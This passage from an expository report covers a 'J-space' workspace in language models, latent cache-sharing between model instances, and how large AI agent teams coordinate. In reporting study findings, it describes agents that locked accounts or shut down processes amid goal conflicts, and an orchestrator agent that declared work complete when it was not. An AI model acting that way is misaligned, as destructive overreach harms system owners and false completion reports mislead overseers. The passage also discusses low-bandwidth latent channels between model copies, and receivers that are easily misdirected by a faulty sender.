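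Other components, called attention heads, move information between positions. The researchers identified the 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers that copied J-space contents most strongly and faithfully, and switched them off. In an experiment that planted a concept in the model's activations and asked it what it noticed, this reduced correct reports from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no reduction. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads, so these heads matter much more for sharing J-space contents than for ordinary writing.

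The format of a representation also mattered more than its size. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same strength. This supports the organisation view inside a single model, though the format works only because so many components connect to it.

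### Selection and capacity

To test whether contents compete, the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the internal state followed the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where J-space begins, it settled close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a certain proportion. Even with an equal blend, the state ended up near one of the two countries in most sentences. This is a kind of selection between two readings of one word, not between two plans.

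How much J-space can hold depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the variance in the model's activations | Never more than 10% |
| J-lens vectors active at one position and layer | About 25 |
| Unrelated words from a list present across all J-space layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated words from a list present at a single layer | 1 or 2 |

The figure of 25 overstates the number of separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", its J-space also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in J-space within the first few items, so J-space was evidently representing the category rather than each word separately. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

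Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), say that people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. The counts for the model, six ideas spread over many layers or one or two at a single layer, are roughly similar, but they measure something different. A person who loses an item from working memory may have no other record of it, whereas a language model can use attention to look back at any earlier position. The lens also recognises only concepts with single-token names, so it may miss some of what the model represents.

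A dual-task test gave a mixed result. The model copied out a sentence while instructed to concentrate on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, tokens where one appeared also had the other in 46 percent of cases, close to the 53 percent expected if they did not affect each other. When the model had to think of citrus fruits and also calculate 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer shared a token in only 9 percent of cases, compared with an expected 29 percent. The answer appeared prominently somewhere in the response in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the calculation was the only extra task.

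So J-space can hold two ideas at once, but a calculation tends to push other content out. Similarly, people in the moving-dot experiment took in colour and motion together but decided about them one at a time. However, the model puts every token through the same number of layers, so it does not queue as people do, and competition shows up as a missing result rather than a delay.

### The comparison with the brain

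Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They call the study a landmark and see several parallels with the human workspace. A model can report what is in J-space, only a small share of the model's information enters it, many circuits can use the same content, and routine processing happens outside it. They are especially interested that nobody designed J-space. If brains and language models both developed a workspace, it may be a general solution for using information flexibly.

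Dehaene and Naccache also think that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated. They accept that the tests with blended words and double tasks, which Anthropic added during their exchanges, point to a system with limited capacity. But in their theory, ignition depends partly on whether something else already occupies the workspace, and the blended-word test did not vary what else was in J-space. They suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether J-space responds abruptly while the earlier layers respond gradually.

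Recurrence is a larger difference. The brain's workspace keeps a content active through loops between regions, whereas in a language model information moves only forward through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest two partial substitutes. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next. In a preliminary test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so that "river" always followed an earlier "violin". Removing J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. This suggests that J-space helps carry information across a gap in time even without loops.

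Claude has no hemispheres, but they wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, as a split-brain patient's hemispheres do. They do not propose a design, but an engineer might divide the residual stream into two halves, give each half different facts, and gradually add connections between them. This would test the bandwidth view more cleanly than split-brain surgery can. Each half would need its own output, because a shared one would produce a single answer even if the halves disagreed.

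### Is it a workspace or a by-product?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) also contains two more sceptical responses. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Eleos AI, distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these form a unified stream, with common mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream is a full global workspace that connects specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. The third requires modules that could receive a broadcast, and nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of such modules.

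They also point out that the lens selects representations for their effect on later output, so their wide influence is less surprising. Each representation might have its effect through a different mechanism. The researchers partly address this by testing features that another tool, a sparse autoencoder, had found independently. The network amplified the features most closely aligned with J-space more than the others. But the researchers used the lens to measure that alignment, so the comparison is not fully independent of it. The blended-word test is more independent because its main measurement did not use the lens.

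Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how such a structure could arise from learning to predict words. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before the rest of the text is available. Many circuits may later use that fact, so it helps if they all represent it in the same way. Any direction in the residual stream would work if all the circuits used it. In some texts the next word is "basketball", so training repeatedly favours the direction linked to that word, while other directions tend to cancel out. The shared format therefore ends up close to the output vocabulary.

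This is a plausible account of where J-space comes from, and it fits the finding that J-space exists before a model is trained as an assistant. J-space is still useful under this account, since the swaps show that the model reasons with its contents. Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. If the account is right, though, J-space developed because circuits needed a common format for facts, not because they had conflicting plans to reconcile.

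Nanda and two colleagues also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed results. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, and the attempts to make the model hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This could have a simpler explanation in that model: its representation of "Paris" might be little more than "France" plus "capital city", so changing the country would change the answer without a separate second step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and considers the core findings replicated.

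Huang and Wang later extended the method to models that take both images and text. Their version of the lens expresses the contents of both the image-processing and language-producing parts of the model as words. When a model was shown a picture of a bicycle, the question it was asked determined which concepts, such as the object or its colour, became easiest to read. Changing these concepts redirected answers that required several steps of reasoning. Concepts became readable early in training, but the model learned to select the relevant ones reliably only later. The same functions appeared in models from several families, although their internal organisation differed.

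These results make it less likely that J-space is specific to Claude. They don't settle whether a workspace has to be verbal, because this lens also translates everything into words. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

### One token at a time

An instance's output is also a serial stage, though a much simpler one. At each step, the software that runs the model picks one token and discards the other candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits, and usually far fewer because text is predictable. The chosen token joins the context and can influence everything the instance computes afterward.

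This stage comes closer than J-space to combining narrow capacity, one-at-a-time processing, broadcast and exclusive control. A language model can act only by producing tokens, even when it uses a tool, so a circuit that raises the probability of a token that isn't selected has no other way to act. All of an instance's internal processes share a single final path, as they do in an animal with one body in Redgrave and colleagues' account.

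Besides tokens, attention also carries information from one step to the next. Each layer at a later position can read the internal results of earlier positions, but only those from lower layers. A result that first appears near the top of the network can therefore influence only the few remaining layers at later positions. To go through the whole network again, it has to become a token. In a model whose residual stream consists of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, this reduces about 131,000 bits at one position to a 17-bit token.

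The limit matters when a problem has more steps than the layers can handle. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. A much longer calculation would run out of layers, and the model would have to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Writing lets the model reason for as many steps as it needs, but it must repeatedly put its conclusions into text, which can carry very little information at a time.

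Choosing one token also does not commit the model to a plan. Gurnee and colleagues describe a test in which Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24. It derived 24 several times but kept writing 48, announced that it would now give the right answer, and finally gave 48. Producing one token at a time prevents an instance from taking two actions at once, but does little to stop it from contradicting itself over the course of a text, as it did repeatedly here.

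### Many copies, many workspaces

Each copy of a model has its own residual stream and therefore its own J-space contents, which are available to that copy's circuits but not to any other copy. Even a single instance may have more than one workspace. Butlin and colleagues leave open whether each pass through the layers would have a separate stream of experience or one stream would extend over the whole instance.

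J-lens vectors depend on a model's weights, so the pattern for "spider" is the same in every copy of the model. A latent channel could in principle transfer J-space contents between copies without translating them, and it would need little bandwidth. Naming 25 active tokens takes about 425 bits, plus a little more for their strengths, compared with 131,000 bits for the full residual stream in the example above. The J-space study did not test such transfers, and a list of active words might leave out how the concepts relate to one another.

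Even if a transfer succeeded, the receiving copy might not act on what it received, as the Spanish passages show. The copies would also still have separate outputs. Competing circuits inside one instance all contribute to a single token, whereas two copies can issue opposite commands at the same moment. The conflict will not appear in either copy's J-space until information about it enters that copy's context or activations.

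## Experiments that link several model instances

Since 2025, some researchers have linked instances of a model through latent channels as well as text, and others have compared teams that make decisions in different ways. Most of these experiments measured a team's accuracy or speed, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a team acts as one.

### A shared attention cache

In each layer of a language model, attention computes a key and a value for every token. Later tokens match their queries against the keys, which determines how much they draw on each value. The model keeps the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Normally each instance has its own cache.

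Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025), in *Hogwild! Inference*, let several instances of one model use the same cache. They gave the instances names, such as Alice and Bob, and told them to cooperate, but did not assign any roles. With two instances, the system works like this:

1. A common block of the cache holds the instructions and the task. Alice and Bob each also have a block for the paragraph they are writing.
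2. In a single pass through the network, each instance produces one token, and the system adds that token's keys and values to the instance's block.
3. On the next pass, Alice reads the common block, then Bob's unfinished paragraph, then Alice's own. Bob reads the common block, then Alice's paragraph, then Bob's own.
4. A stored token now has a different position for each reader. The model marks positions by rotating keys and queries, and only the difference between their angles matters. The system can therefore leave thousands of stored keys alone and rotate just the new query, once for each block.
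5. When an instance finishes a paragraph, the system moves it to the end of the common block under the instance's name, as in a group chat.

In one example, the instances had to calculate x² + x⁴ for x = 1, 2 and 3. Bob offered to do 1 and 3 and leave 2 to Alice, and Alice agreed.

The instances could read each other's reasoning but did not always use it. Reasoning models often focused so much on their own text that they missed another instance's solution. So about every thousand tokens, the system asked a randomly chosen instance whether it was doing redundant work. When asked, the instances often noticed that they were, but not always.

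Rodionov and colleagues tested the method on 817 difficult mathematics problems with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Two instances reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than one, and four needed fewer still. One instance wrote 20 tokens a second, two together wrote 36, and four wrote 69. Some small models did badly because the shared text distracted them from the task.

In another comparison, the researchers varied only how much two instances could see of each other's work. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated their cooperation from 1 to 6, where 3 meant basic division of the work. Pairs that saw each other's finished paragraphs scored higher than pairs that saw nothing, and pairs that saw every token immediately scored significantly higher still. This is some evidence for the bandwidth view, since cooperation improved without a selecting stage. However, GPT-4o based its ratings on transcripts,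 so it may have given good scores to instances that talked about cooperating even if their work didn't fit together.

Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, used a similar method and examined duplicated work. They asked copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, for lists such as 100 male names, and told each copy only to avoid repeating the others. The copies began to specialise in names from different cultures. In programming tasks, when two copies started on the same part, others quickly detected the overlap and moved to a different part.

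The researchers compared these groups with equally large groups whose members could not see each other. With few tokens available, both covered about the same amount of the task. The linked copies' advantage grew as the number of copies or tokens increased, because the isolated copies increasingly repeated one another's work. Less duplication is only a modest gain in unity of action, since writing the same function twice wastes effort but does not break a program the way incompatible versions can.

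### How much data a cache carries

*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* gives a formula for the size of a cache. For one piece of text, it is

bits = 2 × tokens × layers × numbers per key × bits per number

*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) uses the model's full embedding dimension as the count of numbers in each key. QwQ-32B stores fewer because groups of attention heads share their keys and values. It has 64 layers and 1,024 numbers per key, and each key comes with a value of the same size. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values for one token take up 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 16 bits, or about 2.1 million bits, compared with 17 bits for the token itself.

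The cache therefore holds about 120,000 times as much data as the text. At 18 tokens a second, each of two instances makes about 38 million bits a second available to the other. This is within the 1.7 to 170 million bits a second estimated earlier for patient BT's remaining callosal fibres.

Nearly all of this is redundant, though, because a copy with the same weights could recompute the keys and values from the words and the order in which the first instance read them. A shared cache saves that computation and removes the wait for a message, but each new token still carries at most 17 bits of new information to the other instance. The shared-cache experiments therefore show the benefit of a fast link more than the benefit of one that carries a lot of information.

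### Passing a cache to the next instance

In other systems, one instance finishes its part and then passes its internal state to the next. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such latent channels, classifies them by whether they send token embeddings, hidden states (the activations between layers) or caches.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. Each earlier agent feeds its last-layer activations, after a small correction, back in as its next input for up to 80 steps. The system then places that agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's.

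They compared cache and text links in two kinds of team. In one, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in a chain. In the other, specialists in mathematics, science and code worked separately and a summarizer combined their answers. By their theoretical estimate, one latent step could express as much as several hundred tokens. In the experiments, using caches instead of text raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percent in chains and 4.6 percent in teams with a summarizer, and made both about four times faster.

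For two sizes of model, Zou and colleagues report all four combinations on two mathematics competitions and a set of advanced science questions. The average accuracies were:

| | Text | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| Specialists and summarizer | 55.8% | 57.2% |

Changing either the channel or the structure made a difference of one or two points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, because each competition has only 30 problems and a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

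In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) linked different models by training a small network to merge one model's cache into the other's. On a general knowledge test, Qwen3-0.6B scored 35.5 percent alone, 41.0 percent with written advice from another small model, and 42.9 percent with that model's cache. Writing the advice took 1.3 seconds, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

Fu and colleagues also got much of this improvement by merging Qwen3-0.6B's cache with one from an identical copy given the same question. Across four tests, average accuracy was 41.5 percent for a model with ordinary extra training, 46.4 percent with the copy's cache and 48.0 percent with the other model's. The copy added no new knowledge, so the extra processing must have helped by itself.

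Some newer systems send less data. *KVMARK* (2026) describes one that keeps only 10 to 20 percent of the positions in the cache. The system in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer, chosen for its usefulness to the task. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the formula gives these amounts:

| What the sender passes on | Bits per token position |
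|---|---|
| Text | 17 |
| Cache of one layer | 33,000 |
| Last-layer activations | 66,000 |
| Cache of all layers, for 10–20% of positions | 118,000–236,000 on average |
| Cache of all layers | 1.2 million |

Even the cache of one layer is almost 2,000 times larger than the text.

### Sending the wrong cache

He and Wu showed that a broadcast can improve a network's answers without the receiver combining the broadcast with its own knowledge. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a similar test on systems that pass caches from a sender to a receiver. They replaced the sender's cache with one of the same size from a different question. If the receiver needs what the sender computed about the original question, its accuracy should fall.

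In the first set of tests, only the sender received the relevant facts, four invented statements that each paired a name with a signal word (for example, "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel"). The receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs of LatentMAS when it had the cache made from the statements containing the answer. With a cache made from statements that did not contain the answer, it got 23 to 25 percent right, about what guessing would give.

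The second set used standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, where both agents could see the whole question. With three sizes of Qwen3, giving the receiver a cache from another question changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues had reported for chains. In the medical test, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently worked better with a normal cache before its own, but it hardly mattered which question that cache came from.

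Cheng and colleagues also tested two other systems on the invented statements. KVComm sent the cache from about a third of the layers, and its receiver answered 32 percent correctly with the right cache and 23 percent with the wrong one. In the released version of Fu and colleagues' system, having the right cache made no detectable difference. A wide channel can fail to deliver information even when the receiver needs it.

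The four pairs of seven-letter strings in the invented statements contain at most about 260 bits, which text can easily carry. When Cheng and colleagues put the statements in the receiver's prompt as text, Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly. They did not intend this as a comparison of text and caches, but it shows that the task did not need a high-bandwidth channel.

The receiver was also easy to mislead. When it received the statements for a different question, about 64 percent of its answers matched the correct answer to that other question. This readiness to accept what another instance sends could help a team that has to adopt a common plan, but it could also let one faulty sender misdirect the whole team.

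### Comparing ways to organise a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the structure of teams of AI agents that communicated through text. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each structure had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In decentralised teams, all the agents could debate with one another until they agreed. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided up the work and checked the results. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct links between agents.

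The table shows how much the average success rate changed relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

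In a sixth set of tasks, which used a computer's command line, independent teams did 1.7 percent better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2 percent worse.

The financial tasks suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Across the tasks, adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

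Kim and colleagues also classified errors, which brings their study closer than most to measuring unity.

| Measure | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on all tasks | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Logical contradictions | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
| Coordination failures | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Coordination failures include misread messages, two agents claiming the same job, and agents acting on different versions of the facts. Decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams all sent about 11 messages per task, estimated by multiplying the average number of messages per turn by the average number of turns. The teams therefore differed much more in who talked to whom than in how often. Centralised teams contradicted themselves less and had fewer coordination failures than decentralised ones, as the organisation view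 predicts. Hybrid teams had the most routes for messages and by far the most coordination failures, which is hard to reconcile with the bandwidth view.

But the more consistent teams did not succeed more often. Decentralised teams did slightly better overall, perhaps because their agents explored more possibilities. Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' transcripts that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, but this estimate did not significantly predict success after they accounted for other features of the teams. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

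Independent teams scored zero by definition, which is a problem with the measure. Their agents had no way to coordinate, so their actions could not count as a coordination failure, even if they conflicted.

Larger teams need more coordination. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. This suggests that adding instances eventually takes more work to coordinate than it saves, though the best team size depends on the task and how the team is structured.

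### How many messages a task needs

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically how much agents need to communicate. It assumes idealised transformers that each hold a different part of the input and send one token at a time. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

Looking up a single fact needs almost no communication. Every agent receives the question, and whichever one finds the answer sends it to the manager. The number of messages stays the same however large the input or the team is.

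Tracking a changing state takes more communication. Suppose 32 agents have to find out whether a list of 1,024 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Each agent checks its own 32 digits, then the agents combine their results in pairs, which takes five rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the team needs about 37 steps, while a single agent needs 1,024. The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents.

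The remaining kind of task requires a chain of facts, such as finding the friend of someone's boss. The manager first broadcasts a question asking who the boss is. The agent that holds this fact replies, and the manager then broadcasts a second question asking who the boss's friend is. The number of messages required is proportional to the number of facts in the chain, and adding agents does not shorten the chain.

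This last procedure is very similar to a global workspace, because one question at a time reaches every agent and the agent with the relevant knowledge responds. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no method can use fewer messages, apart from constant factors. So for this kind of task, a serial broadcast with very low bandwidth is enough. But the manager has to know what to ask. Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist would make little progress with this method, because neither knows which of the other's facts are relevant.

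### Agreement without a selecting stage

Large groups can also settle on one option without an orchestrator or a vote count. In 2024 Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia gave identical agents a choice between two options with meaningless names. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others currently preferred and then chose again. The researchers described the probability of choosing an option as

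P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents that prefer the option minus the share that prefer the other one. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

Suppose 60 percent of a large group prefer the first option, so that m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent has a 69 percent chance of choosing that option. This is more than 60 percent, so the majority tends to grow until about 98 percent agree. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55 percent and the majority shrinks. In a large group, agreement spreads only if β is greater than 1.

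De Marzo and colleagues found that β was higher for models with better language understanding and lower in larger groups. Each model could therefore reach consensus only in groups up to a certain size. For the best models of the time, this limit was about ten times the typical size of informal human groups.

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed that agents can settle on a shared name without seeing the whole group. The agents met in pairs, each tried to choose the same name as its partner, and each remembered only its own recent encounters. A committed minority that always used a different name could eventually make the rest switch, so a group without a selecting stage may let a few members decide what everyone adopts.

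These experiments show that agents can agree without a selecting stage or a wide channel. An agent's preference between two options is only one bit. The selection happens through many small decisions to follow the majority, much like the distributed competition Cisek describes in the brain.

But the options were equally good and no agent had private evidence for either. If only one of 1,000 agents had discovered that the popular option would delete a database, the others could have overruled it by following the majority. The agents also had no work in progress that changing their minds could disrupt.

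### Channel and structure together

The next table sorts the experiments by channel and by whether the team has a selecting stage. A "narrow" channel carries text or less, and a "wide" one carries activations or caches.

| | Narrow channel | Wide channel |
|---|---|---|
| No selecting stage | Identical agents agree on an arbitrary name. Decentralised teams succeed in 47.7% of tasks, with 3.2% coordination failures. | Instances that share a cache answer faster and duplicate less work. Chains that pass on caches are 2.8% more accurate than chains that use text. |
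| Selecting stage | Centralised teams succeed in 46.3% of tasks, with 1.8% coordination failures. | Specialists with a summarizer are 4.6% more accurate with caches than with text. **Empty:** no experiment here has a stage that binds every instance to one plan. |

The figures in different cells mostly come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared directly. Only Zou and colleagues ran the same teams with both channels and both structures. Their summarizer combined finished answers but didn't control what the specialists did next. Shang's Global Workspace Agents would belong with the centralised teams, but have no experimental results.

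Even the experiments in the row without a selecting stage involved some selection. Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams had to reach a consensus, and in the chains only the last agent could answer. The shared-cache experiments ended with the model reading all the instances' work and writing one answer, which could hide a conflict by leaving out one side of it.

### Measuring unity of action

Accuracy and speed are weak evidence of unity, since even a perfectly unified team may carry out a bad plan. The overwritten files that Mieczkowski and colleagues reported are more informative, but the researchers did not test what happens when a plan changes.

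An experimenter could do this by giving each instance its own terminal and part of a shared project, changing the plan halfway through, and calculating

conflict rate = conflicting actions / all actions affected by the change

An action conflicts if it continues the old plan or undoes work that another instance has done under the new one. The experimenter would count conflicting actions for a fixed time after the plan changes and compare the count with that from a similar run in which the plan stayed the same.

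Suppose 20 instances are building a program and the plan switches from one database to another. In the next five minutes, they take 200 actions involving a database, and 30 of these still use the old one, so the conflict rate is 15 percent. If the rate is 2 percent in runs without a change, the change accounts for 13 percentage points. The experimenter could also record how long the rate takes to return to 2 percent and how many instances abandon work they have already started.

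A low conflict rate can be misleading. An idle team has no conflicts, so the experimenter also needs to measure how much useful work the team does. A gate that blocks unapproved actions may prevent every conflict while the instances keep trying to follow the old plan, so the experimenter should count attempted and completed actions separately. Identical copies with the same context may agree without communicating, so each needs different information. The experimenter could also send some instances a plan meant for another team, much as Cheng and colleagues swapped caches, to see whether they act on the message or reach the right plan by themselves.

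To fill the table properly and test the two views' predictions, the experimenter would run four versions of one team. The instances would exchange either text or caches, in each case with and without a stage that binds every instance to the selected plan. In the example with 200 actions, a rate of 15 percent would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points if the actions were independent. Actions by the same instance are not independent, so the experimenter would have to repeat each version many times to detect a small difference.

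## How large agent teams are coordinated in practice

Developers have used teams of up to 10,000 instances for software and mathematics. They report that the instances communicate through messages, files and databases, and don't mention latent channels. These teams therefore provide no evidence about what a wider channel would do, but they differ greatly in who makes decisions. Most of the accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures.

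### Splitting a search and splitting a program

In June 2025, two companies gave advice that seemed to conflict. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a web research feature in which a lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its own context, in case the context overflows. The lead then gives each of several subagents a different part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and report to the lead, which decides whether more research is needed. On Anthropic's own test, this team did 90.2 percent better than a single agent. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which a single agent searching step by step failed to do.

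Part of the gain probably came from extra computing rather than from organisation. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On another search test, token count alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores. More communication did not always help. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and that the agents distracted one another with too many updates. The later version starts three to five subagents at a time.

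In the same month Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan argued that agents need the full record of one another's work, because a short message leaves out earlier decisions. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, retells Yan's example of two agents each building part of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Neither sees the other's work, so the parts don't match. Giving both agents the full task did not solve the problem. Yan blamed "too dispersed" decision-making as well as a lack of shared context, so the essay gives some support to both the organisation and bandwidth views.

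The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest, since Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for work with many dependencies, including most coding. For example, the parts of a game have to work together, while agents can list each company's directors independently.

Cognition (2026) announced ten months later that Devin now used several agents for some kinds of work. According to a summary on the site gu-log, the main rule is that only one agent at a time changes the code, while the others contribute ideas and criticism. This is a very simple form of exclusive control of action. One of the other agents reviews the code without the history of how it was written, and finds about two bugs per proposed change. A lack of shared context may therefore be an advantage for checking, since a reviewer who knows the writer's reasons may accept the same mistake.

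### Teams of equals

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first ran its agents without a leader. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, written early in 2026 by its engineer Wilson Lin, describes agents with equal status that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, which it had to lock first. Some agents failed to release the lock. Even when locking worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

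Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This removed the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes that reduced the risk of conflict, and the project kept changing without getting closer to its goal.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working without a leader, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system, which tracks changes to the code, made the second choose another. Each file locked only one task, so agents working on different tasks did not have to wait for one another. In two weeks, the team wrote a 100,000-line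 compiler for just under $20,000.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. It failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because that was a single giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved the problem with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. The agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again, without a leader or a wider communication channel.

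Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, exchanging clear requests and responses, but do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no agreed hierarchy. 冷眸's Chinese-language digest of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), gives two examples. When facts were scattered among the agents, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent could with all the facts. Agents with conflicting goals sometimes locked accounts or shut down processes before working out the source of the conflict. These results suggest that agent teams need to share more information and have someone to settle disputes.

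### Work that needs little unity

In the same study, the 45 agents that used a shared forum while searching for vulnerabilities found 266, using about 27 million output tokens. Agents that searched independently found 21 with 6.5 million. The coordinated team therefore found about three times as many per token, but about half of its discoveries came from parts of the code that the independent agents weren't told to search. In the directories that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both groups, so coordination seems to have changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they searched.

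Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) reports a test of an Anthropic product that lets a lead agent divide work among up to 1,000 subagents. The team consistently found 66 of 70 bugs hidden in a program, while a single agent found at most 27. The lead divided the job and collected the results, but the subagents did not need a common plan while they worked, because finding one bug rarely interferes with finding another.

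Many agents can share even the work of writing software if someone has already made the main decisions. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into the programming language Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the project started with written rules for the translation. Claude then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, and separate sessions criticised the result before Sumner divided the work among 64 agents. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The old program already defined what each part had to do, so the agents had far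 fewer design questions to disagree about.

### When the orchestrator gets in the way

After the team of equals failed, Cursor organized its agents into a hierarchy. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the successive designs, using the company's attempt to build a web browser as its example. In the first hierarchy, one agent wrote a plan, a second carried it out with the help of workers, and a third judged the result. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the whole team had to wait for the slowest worker, and the fixed plan could not adapt to new problems.

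Cursor then let one agent plan and supervise continuously. This agent had to explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the work itself, and declare the job complete when it wasn't. Lin concludes that it had too many roles at once.

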